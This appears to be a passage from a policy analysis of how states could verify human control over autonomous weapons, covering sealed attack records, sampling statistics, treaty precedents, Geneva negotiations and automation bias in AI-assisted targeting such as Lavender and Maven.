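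A hash tree could help hide how many attacks a state makes and when. The national server could combine the entries from all consoles and send the organisation one root hash every hour, including hours without attacks. It would also have to add dummy entries to make every tree the same size, because the number of hashes needed to check one record would otherwise roughly indicate how many records there are. Someone who stole the organisation's hashes would then find 24 a day, in peace or war. But the organisation would no longer have a list of attacks to choose from, and would have to learn of a strike from other evidence before asking for its record.

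### Who inside the state can read them

Commanders and their military lawyers can normally read the records of their own attacks, because their posts give them the clearance and a reason to look. But when they review those records, they are judging decisions they made or advised on. A lawyer from another command would be more independent but might not have access.

Inspectors general work inside the defence ministry but outside the chain of command. In a quarterly report to Congress, the lead inspector general said that US Southern Command had paused its attacks on suspected drug boats in late June 2026, partly to review its procedures. The command resumed them in August with revised guidance on identifying boats before an attack. When the Daily Beast asked what had changed, the command replied that its findings were "kept internal" (*Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*).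 The public learned that the command had revised its guidance, but not what the earlier guidance had lacked.

Prosecutors can often obtain a classified file but may be unable to use it, since the accused normally has to see the evidence. The government must then declassify the material or persuade the court to accept a summary. If it does neither, the case may collapse.

Legislators depend on what the defence ministry shows them. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean, then killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. Hegseth refused to publish the full video but agreed to show it to the armed services committees (Lawrence, 2025, *Group of lawmakers will be shown full video of controversial U.S. boat*). Congress put pressure on him with a provision that would cut his travel funds by a quarter until the committees received unedited copies (Flaherty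 and O'Brien, 2025, *Lawmakers move to compel Hegseth to release military video of Sept. 2*). Senate Republicans blocked a separate bill to release the footage to the public (Fox News, *Hegseth says Pentagon will not release full, unedited video*).

Lawmakers who saw the video disagreed about it. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed* cites a source who said the video follows the two men for about an hour as they try to right the boat. The Democrat Jim Himes called it one of the most troubling things he had ever seen. The Republican Tom Cotton thought the men were trying to save the drugs and "stay in the fight". Footage of the boat also could not show what instructions the admiral who ordered the second attack had received. So Democrats demanded the written orders too, Castanet reports. Those orders are the part of the file closest to an authorisation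 record.

Judges can demand to see secret documents, but they are not always willing to. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in New York ordered the government to give the judge, for private review, the legal memo it uses to justify the boat strikes. The ACLU, which is a party to the case, says in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) that the court also rejected several of the government's grounds for secrecy. The order went further than the judge in Turse's case would go, though a legal memo contains fewer operational details than a strike file.

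### Lost, withheld and edited recordings

None of these readers can examine a record unless the armed forces kept it and can find it. The commission that investigated the Hawija strike, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, learned from its research that an F-16 had filmed the damage the next morning. In a letter to the minister, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) wrote that it had repeatedly asked the ministry for the footage over a year and a half. NL Times reports that the ministry told the commission the video had been destroyed.

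The commission published its report in January 2025 without having seen the footage. In March a newspaper wrote about the missing video, and within days the ministry found it on a system at Leeuwarden air base. A search in 2022 had missed it. The minister then offered members of parliament a confidential viewing (Brekelmans, 2025). The ministry may have searched badly in 2022, but an outsider could not have known whether the failure was deliberate.

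A state can also show part of a recording and withhold the part that matters. After an Israeli drone killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024, Israel let Australia's special adviser, Mark Binskin, watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2024). Binskin concluded that the Israeli forces had not knowingly or deliberately attacked the aid workers. Declassified Australia's *EVIDENCE WITHHELD IN ISRAELI KILLINGS OF AID WORKERS* (2024), which is strongly critical of Israel, says that Israel holds detailed audio and has not given it to the Australian authorities. If so, Binskin had to judge what the attackers knew without the audio, the evidence most likely to show it.

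The Pentagon's handling of the boat strikes is a plainer case of selective release. Hegseth called the full video from 2 September top secret, but he, President Trump and Southern Command had been posting edited clips of some two dozen attacks on social media for weeks, as Good Morning America reports. The clips do not disprove the secrecy claim, since editing can remove sensitive details, but they show that the Pentagon could make strike footage safe to publish when it wanted to. By August 2026 it was reporting that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Officials quoted anonymously in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called that claim a joke, and neither side can convince the other without the recordings.

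### What an early seal changes

If the Dutch ministry had given parliament a hash of the Hawija footage in June 2015, members would have known that the footage existed, and in 2025 they could have checked whether the file from Leeuwarden was the original. The hash would not have let anyone see the video sooner or stopped a technician from deleting it.

Seals could also limit selective release. With a hash for each second of video, viewers could confirm that a published clip came from the sealed recording and see which seconds were missing. But the hashes match only if the state publishes the clip exactly as the camera stored it, so blurring the height and zoom figures in the picture would make the check fail. The recorder would therefore need to store the picture and the figures separately, each with its own hash, so that the state could release one without the other.

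The state would still decide when, if ever, to open the record. Altmann says it is unknown whether states will choose to show original records to the world or their own publics. Gubrud and Altmann expect them to have a motive, since sealed records can refute false accusations, and this motive is strong when the state is innocent. Whoever flew the Kargu-2 drones in Libya could have opened sealed approvals to answer the claim that the drones attacked autonomously. STM, which only built the drones, can do little more than deny the claim.

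If a state opens its records whenever they clear it, observers will also learn something from its refusals. After seeing nineteen records, they will wonder why the state withholds the twentieth. The state can reply that opening it would expose an informant, and this may be true. That reply would be harder to make if the state had declared beforehand that it would open certain items on request, such as the approval, the identity codes and the time of the command, which reveal nothing about an informant and little about a camera.

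A state could start before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that rivals could build confidence in each other by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. If the doubts are domestic, a court or an audit office could hold them instead. A committee watching a classified video could then at least be sure that nobody had edited it since the day of the attack.

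## How an outside body could check records it does not hold

A committee that watches one sealed recording can be sure that nobody edited it, but it learns nothing about the attacks it did not ask about. The treaty implementing organisation in the Gubrud and Altmann scheme would have to judge whether a state kept all its attacks under human control from a list of hashes and a small number of opened records.

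### From registration to a finding

The procedure starts before any fighting. In the 2013 version, each state declares the autonomous weapons it will destroy and the programmes it will end, and registers all its remotely operated weapons with the organisation. Under European agreements, states give each other photographs of their tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Altmann suggests exchanging the same kind of information about each type of uncrewed weapon, and adding its size. An inspector on an air base can then check that a drone is on the register and has a working glass box.

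Once fighting begins, the organisation collects the hashes on inspection visits or through a secure channel. It then chooses which attacks to examine. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann wanted it to ask for a record only when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Altmann's later version also allows a random choice, which is a considerable improvement because an autonomous attack on a lorry in an empty field may leave no one to complain. Choosing at random also involves no accusation, so the organisation can do it every year without a diplomatic quarrel.

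Hashes can also stop the state from predicting the draw and the organisation from rigging it. After the state has deposited its hashes, each side picks a long random number and gives the other side a hash of it. Once both have done so, they reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which records the organisation will examine.

If the draw includes Sergeant Ruiz's attack, the organisation waits until the record no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months, and then asks for it. The state hands over the files, and the organisation checks them against the hash it already holds. If they match, examiners check whether the command came before the launch, whether the use-of-force identifier reached the drone, whether the identity codes belong to people who were on duty, and whether a hand moves on the controls at 14:06:55.

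The examiners may conclude that a person gave the command, that nobody did, or that the record does not settle the matter. Neither version of the scheme sets a standard of proof for this judgement. The scheme also needs a rule for damaged and missing files, because a state could otherwise hide 20 attacks by losing 20 files. Disks sometimes fail, so one lost record proves little, but the organisation should count lost records against the state once there are more than ordinary faults would explain.

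### How many records to examine

Let N be the number of recorded attacks, d the number that lacked a human decision, and n the number of records the organisation draws at random. The probability that the sample contains none of the d attacks is

C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. If 20 of 1,000 attacks lacked a human decision, a sample of 100 misses all of them with a probability of about 12 per cent, and so includes at least one with a probability of about 88 per cent. A sample of 30 includes at least one with a probability of about 46 per cent. The same formula gives the other figures in this table, all for 1,000 recorded attacks:

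| Attacks without a human decision | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 46% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

Random sampling detects repeated behaviour well but can easily miss an isolated case. Within a year, it will probably catch a force that lets its drones choose targets every week, but there is a fair chance it will miss one that did so on a single night.

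The sample does not have to grow with the number of attacks, as long as the share that lacked a human decision stays the same. If 200 of 10,000 attacks lacked one, a random sample of 100 records would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 did, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

These figures hold only if examiners recognise every bad record they open. If they recognise only half, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls from 88 to about 64 per cent, and they would need to open about 200 records to restore it to 88. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they treat the examiners' mistakes as independent. If the state staged all 20 approvals in the same way and the examiners do not recognise the method, they will miss all 20 however many records they open.

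A hundred ten-minute records hold about 17 hours of video from each camera, or 50 hours from all three, which a small team could watch in a week or two. For the state, a greater drawback than the work involved is that the recordings would show outsiders how its drones see and how its officers decide. The organisation could reduce this exposure by asking for the approvals and times of all 100 attacks but the full video of only some, though it would then miss any fraud visible only in the videos it did not request.

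Information from outside the records can improve the chance of finding a violation far more than a larger sample can. Suppose the state recorded 50 attacks on one night, including 5 of its 20 violations that year, and witnesses report that drones behaved strangely that night. If the organisation spends its 30 requests on those 50 attacks, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5 violations. If it spread the same 30 requests over the whole year, its chance of finding any violation would be less than half.

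### How a state could cheat

The simplest way to defeat the check is to leave an attack unrecorded, because the organisation can select records only from the list of hashes. Munition accounts could reveal the omission. Suppose a force received 1,200 missiles for its drones, still holds 150 and has sent 20 back as faulty. It should have fired 1,030. If the glass boxes registered only 1,000 launches, the force would have to explain what happened to the other 30 missiles.

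In wartime the force will have plenty of explanations for missing missiles, since crews lose them in crashes and the enemy bombs depots. Twenty unrecorded attacks could easily go unnoticed among genuine losses. The method works best for expensive missiles with serial numbers, which an army counts anyway. It would hardly work for the small drones that Ukraine uses by the hundreds of thousands each month.

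Wreckage and witnesses provide a separate check that the state does not control. If people film an explosion at 02:15 and find pieces of a drone, the organisation can look for an identifier from around that time. The victim of an unrecorded attack has good reason to preserve the pieces, but it also has a reason to invent attacks, so the organisation would itself have to examine the wreckage.

A state could also keep a second, unregistered set of weapons. Inspectors might find them on a base or see them in an exercise, and other governments might spot them with their own satellites. A wreck without a glass box would be very strong evidence of such weapons. Gubrud and Altmann would also require soldiers and citizens to report violations, and national law to punish violators. All this makes it risky to hide a fleet of large drones, but a few hundred small ones fit in a garage. A state might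 bring them out only for a war in which it no longer cared about being caught.

Staged approvals are harder to detect because the record looks complete. In these cases the drone picks its own target, and either software at the console supplies the command or an operator presses the button on cue. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could have controlled.

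Suppose eight operators were on duty and the force recorded 40 attacks in five minutes. Each operator would have had one minute per attack. In Ruiz's case, 5 minutes and 44 seconds passed between the software's label and the launch. At that pace, eight teams would average about seven attacks every five minutes. The organisation would be right to ask for all 40 records, although the timing alone would not show whether an approval was forged or was given by someone who did not look.

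A state carefully hiding autonomous fire would make its records show a slower decision, for instance by backdating the moment when the operator first saw the target. But the enemy knows when its own equipment came into view. If a launcher drove out of a barn four seconds before the drone fired its missile, a record that the operator saw it and deliberated for five minutes is false. The enemy's logs could therefore be among the best evidence of autonomous fire, if it is willing to show them.

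Finally, the state can refuse to hand over a record. If a treaty allowed even a few refusals, the sampling would usually fail to reveal violations. In the example with 20 violations among 1,000 attacks, a sample of 100 contains two violations on average. If the state could refuse three requests without consequences, it could hide every violation in the sample about 87 per cent of the time.

A better rule would let the state withhold the sensitive parts but require it to open the approval, the identity codes and the times in every case. Any further refusal would count as a failed check. The organisation still could not force a government to comply, but it could report the refusal to the other members, who would have to decide how to respond.

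### What other treaties have managed

Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. The landmine and cluster munition treaties rely partly on reports by the states themselves, and in practice a network of non-governmental organisations, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, has become their verification mechanism. Gubrud and Altmann want a similar body for autonomous weapons. However, states have little reason to break the ban on dumdum bullets, which nobody expects to win a war, and would be much more tempted to use a weapon that reacts faster than the enemy.

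The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, inspects factories as well as arsenals under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets, so the treaty lets them cover equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors see. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can set the instrument to compare it only with a library of relevant chemicals, so that the analysis does not reveal the company's other products. An organisation checking attack records could similarly use software to test times and signatures without displaying the rest of the file.

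The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A challenge is an open accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. If states treated requests for attack records the same way, they would rarely use the right to challenge, and nearly all the checking would depend on the random draw.

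Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in several attacks in 2017 and 2018. They relied on samples, munition remnants, witnesses and satellite images because Syria's own declarations would not have revealed the attacks.

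**Nuclear material.** Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts of nuclear plants, count containers and measure a random selection. To decide how many to measure, they use an approximation of the sampling formula above:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where β is the probability of missing every one of d falsified containers that they are willing to accept. With 1,000 containers, 20 of them falsified, and a 12 per cent risk of missing them all, the formula gives a sample of about 100.

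Accounts of this kind rarely balance perfectly, even in peacetime. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the books of its Tokai reprocessing plant had developed a gap of about 200 kilograms of plutonium over 25 years. Most of the gap came from poor estimates and from material in the waste. An army's missile accounts during a war will surely balance less well.

An outside body that checks only registered weapons could miss unregistered ones. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at the same complex they had been visiting. In response, the agency's members agreed on wider rights of access, including to undeclared sites.

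The closest parallel to checking secret attack records is the attempt to inspect warheads without learning how they work. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts designed equipment to measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or a red light. Electronics between the detector and the light, called an information barrier, hid the measurements. Britain and Norway later built such a device together, so that neither had to trust the other's design.

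The glass box raises the same difficulty, because the state must be certain that it leaks nothing and the inspectors must be certain that it gives no false results. But a device can test for weapons-grade plutonium by comparing a measurement with a threshold. No instrument can test for a human decision in this way, so somebody eventually has to watch the video.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let inspectors count heavy weapons, such as tanks and artillery, on bases. The host could generally keep inspectors out of rooms with doors no more than two metres wide, because no tank would fit through. The same rule would be useless for small drones. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2007 and left in 2023, and Altmann calls the treaty defunct. Information exchange and inspections had continued for years but ended when relations between Russia and NATO collapsed.

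### The dispute over verifiability

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of March 2021. It did so partly because it thought there was no technical way to verify compliance at the time, and it doubted that Russia and China would comply.

In his reply, Altmann accepts much of the commission's technical point but claims that checking attacks afterwards would establish human control with adequate certainty.

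The claim is plausible for regular use in a long conflict, and the sampling figures support it if examiners can recognise most bad records. It is much weaker for an enemy that saves its autonomous mode for the first day of a major war, because the result of the check would come months after the fighting had been decided. The commission was therefore right about hidden capabilities, but that does not justify rejecting every limit on how states use them.

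Altmann also suspects that some governments have used claims about verification as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. He describes the history of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in the United States, where verifiability was one of the main points of dispute when the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical questions at the government's request and published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Better technical answers can remove an honest objection without securing the two-thirds majority that the Senate requires.

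He acknowledges that much work remained in 2024. Engineers could develop and test the glass boxes, the algorithms and the links to the organisation in simulations. Tests with real hardware would need the cooperation of states, and he names the Trilateral Initiative and the British and Norwegian work as models. Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack still need separate rules, and researchers would have to study how the scheme would apply to close-in defence guns. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. This seems right for the devices, but his estimate leaves out the cost of inspectors and the political difficulty of letting them in.

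### What states wrote in Geneva

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this scheme would need. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft, does not provide for a register, inspectors or the deposit of hashes. The closest it comes is requiring states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken IHL, so each state would investigate itself, and only when it suspected a violation.

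This duty also applies only to autonomous weapons. A government accused of an autonomous attack can answer that a person controlled the drone, and may then argue that the duty does not apply, even though an outsider would want to see the record in that situation.

The first draft of the group's final report, circulated on 7 July according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), came closer to a duty to keep evidence. Paragraph 39(c) of the draft required the functioning of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to keep this wording.

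In the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegations disagreed about what these words meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records that Mexico welcomed the words as a basis for human control and accountability, and that Peru asked to keep them. Australia and Singapore wanted to require only adequate or sufficient predictability.

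The British delegate pointed out that engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct how an AI system was built, what data went into it and how it arrived at its output, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision maker. On this reading, paragraph 39(c) would have helped an investigator find out why the software labelled a vehicle a rocket launcher, but not whether Captain Berg approved the attack on it. The British point seems correct, so campaigners for accountability would have gained less from the word than they hoped.

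Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The chair's description of the final report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is consistent with this. He spoke of a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons, but did not mention traceability.

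The fate of the duty to investigate is less clear. Ukraine argued that the duty reflects customary law and is not purely an internal matter for each state. Peru was willing to delete the word "internal", which could have left room for outside investigators. On 3 September the chair instead presented a shortened paragraph which, according to a United Nations transcript, kept only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The group adopted its report the next night. When the chair summarised the report a week later, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but did not say whether they still included investigations.

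The agreed definition also makes verification harder. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended as its main function. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore fall under the definition even if its crew always used manual control. This makes it harder to evade the rules by giving a weapon a harmless label, but a system's capability is the property that inspectors are least able to check.

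His explanation of a "specific group of targets" is more helpful. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon selects does not count. An authorisation record could show which of the two was approved if it contained the image or position of the formation the commander had in mind.

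Many states also do not think the law requires a human command for each attack. The ICRC told the session that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel said that people could exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and activation. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene. If these views prevail, the record would have to document the limits set before launch, and a missing command for an individual shot would not count as a violation. The scheme could still seal and sample such records, but it would check a looser rule than the one Gubrud and Altmann had in mind.

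### The mandate until 2028

Supporters of a treaty wanted a quick decision from the review conference of November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the experts had left open.

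Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop".

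The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about applying and implementing IHL, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that they have no mandate to negotiate binding rules and urged governments to act on a resolution for such negotiations, which 163 states backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so it could start negotiations over the objections of the major military powers, but a treaty made without those powers would not give inspectors access to their weapons.

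Russia's position leaves the least room for outside checks. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. A government that wants to make that choice itself is unlikely to let an international body install a glass box on its drones. Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

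### A voluntary version with a trusted intermediary

The mandate's "other possible measures" could include a more modest step, such as Altmann's idea of having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes before any treaty exists. The intermediary might be a neutral government, an international organisation or an office that two rivals set up together.

A state could get part of the benefit by publishing its hashes in a newspaper, since anyone could later use them to check a published video. If the state didn't want to publish the video, the intermediary could watch it in a closed room, compare the hash and tell the rival only whether the record was genuine and showed a person giving the command. This would work rather like the information barrier in the warhead projects, except that a person would replace the electronics, and both governments would have to trust that person's judgement and discretion.

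If the state could choose which attack records to deposit, it would deposit the ones that made it look good. It should therefore announce in advance that it will seal the records of every attack by a certain type of drone, or in a certain area, and let the intermediary choose some of them to open. Even ten a year, chosen at random, would help. If 20 of 1,000 attacks lacked a human decision, the intermediary would have only about an 18 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, but the state could not know beforehand which ten records it would have to show.

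Two states could test this on a firing range, where a leaked recording would do less harm. Crews would fire dummy missiles, some under manual control and some in autonomous mode with a staged approval, and only the organisers would know which were which. The intermediary's examiners would try to identify the autonomous shots from the sealed records. The trial would measure the share of bad records that examiners recognise, now assumed to be half, and show engineers which forgeries the examiners missed.

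## What an approval record shows about human judgement

Even if examiners could spot every staged approval, this would not reveal which officers approved a target after only a glance, because every entry in those files would be genuine.

A state that wants to show human control over an attack has to support three claims: someone gave a command, a particular person gave it, and that person judged the target. A perfect log can establish the first from the command that reached the weapon. It can establish the second, for practical purposes, from the signature, the PIN and the video of the person's hands. It can't establish the third, because someone who approved the attack without judging the target could leave the same entries.

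Captain Berg could leave the same approval record with or without careful judgement. Berg might look for the launch tubes on vehicle A, notice that the satellite image is three days old and consider whether civilians may have moved in nearby. Or Berg might read "launcher, 0.91" and think about a telephone call from home. In both cases, the image stays open for 2 minutes and 50 seconds and Berg signs at 14:06:20. More sensors would make the two cases easier to tell apart, but not with certainty. An eye tracker could confirm that Berg looked at the tubes, but people often look at things without taking them in.

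The difference matters most when software proposes many targets. Suppose it proposes 200, of which 20 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects two. Even if both rejections are correct, 18 wrong targets pass, each with a named approver, a valid signature and a matching position. The review has reduced the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent (18 of 198). An inspector looking for attacks without a human command would find no violation, and could identify the 18 errors only with evidence of what was at each position.

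### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army had relied on a program called Lavender to mark people for bombing in Gaza. According to the text reproduced in JFJFP's *‘Lavender’*, the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers did not have to check thoroughly why it had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Fortune (2024) noted that Israel had historically allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found the person to be a senior Hamas operative.

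The magazines also reported that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking several hundred of its results and finding about 90 per cent correct, which gives the same 10 per cent error rate as the example above. In 20 seconds an officer can confirm that the person is a man, which is reportedly what the officers checked, but can hardly test the evidence that he is a fighter.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. In a longer statement on its data tools, the IDF added that operational commanders, not analysts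 or software, approve strikes.

The two accounts are partly compatible, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds. It asks what happened after the machine's initial assessment. The army described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. The 20 seconds may also have covered only an analyst's check of a name, with a commander examining the strike later. A log that timed both steps would show whether this happened and how often.

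Later work has not settled the question. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, a longer review of the same data might not have caught the errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them. The officers' testimony is good evidence that some reviews were perfunctory but much weaker evidence of how common they were, particularly because the best-known figure is one person's description of their own habit.

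### The pace of the Iran war

American forces used software on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. Palantir's Maven system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The article also cites a Guardian report that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. A reviewer who gets the target, the weapon and the legal reasoning from one system has little independent material to check them against.

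O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign had struck 13,000 targets within a month. Former officials suggested to him that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks.

These numbers don't prove that the reviews were shallow. At 400 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 200 hours of work, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. Staff can also prepare many targets before a war begins. An investigator would need the review times to know whether staff reviewed the targets carefully, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

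*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which in fact rose. The software or hasty reviewers may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that adding AI to a process with human approval makes attacks safer.

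### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The personnel who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab may have made the second mistake.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play drone operators. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy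 fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

The result is striking, but the task encouraged people to defer to the robot. The volunteers had only a faint memory to rely on and no evidence to re-examine, so a second opinion was valuable. Real targeting software is right far more often than a robot giving random advice, which makes following it more sensible and its occasional errors harder to notice.

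In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with a program that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the program's advice influenced their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either program, although they made each decision themselves and a log would have recorded it as theirs. The difficult cases had no single right answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error, and nobody's life depended on the choice.

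How much people defer to AI also depends on what they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants came from the general public, so the pattern may differ among trained analysts, but it is still a good reason to record each reviewer's training with the software.

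### Measuring the human share in an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a combined human and machine system does. The calculation requires data on how often each situation occurs, what the person and the machine can each observe, how accurately they interpret it, and how they divide the decision and the action between them. Engineers can take these probabilities from the design or estimate them from many past decisions.

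The measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. If Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automation measured and computed, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the automation's data let an observer predict every outcome, the share is 0. If they don't help at all, it is 1.

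To apply this to the earlier example, suppose the software examined 1,000 vehicles and proposed 200 of them, and that nobody looked at the other 800. Treat the list as the software's only output, and the proportions as stable probabilities:

| What the reviewer rejects | Attacks | Wrong attacks | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong targets | 198 | 18 | 2% |
| Exactly the 20 wrong targets | 180 | 0 | 14% |
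| 40 targets at random | 160 | 16 on average | 23% |

In the first case the reviewer signed every attack but contributed about 2 per cent to the pattern of outcomes. This fits the main result of Douer and Meyer's analysis of a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement. They found that people often contribute little even when they perform major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

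The table also shows a weakness of the measure. Random rejection scores higher than a perfect review because the formula counts any human influence, sensible or not. A reviewer who carefully checked 200 correct proposals and approved them all would score zero. A low score can therefore show that reviewers are changing very little, but someone still has to check whether any of the proposals needed changing.

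The model also assumes that conditions stay the same and leaves out time, which makes it a poor fit for war. It describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot show whether Berg judged vehicle A. In two later laboratory experiments by the same researchers, its predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed. Participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were, so review can go wrong through too little reliance on a system as well as through automation bias.

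### Signs of genuine review in a log

**Review time.** A log can show how long a reviewer had a target's file open. An average of 20 seconds is a reason to investigate, although a crew that has followed a lorry for three hours may need only a few seconds for the final approval. Variation between targets is more informative than the average, because a reviewer who is weighing the evidence should take longer over a blurred vehicle beside a house than over a tank in a field. Identical times for both would be suspicious. Once supervisors judge reviewers by these times, reviewers can leave the file open while they do something else. A compulsory two-minute wait would also lengthen the recorded times without ensuring that anyone examined the evidence.

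A rejection rate of 1 per cent may mean that the reviewer isn't checking or that the software is good. An independent audit of a random sample can help to show which. If the audit finds that 10 per cent of the proposals were wrong, the reviewer is missing most of the errors. But a unit under pressure to reject more could raise its rate by dropping targets that it doesn't much want to attack. If 20 of 200 proposals were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have a rejection rate of 10 per cent but would still, on average, approve 18 of the wrong ones.

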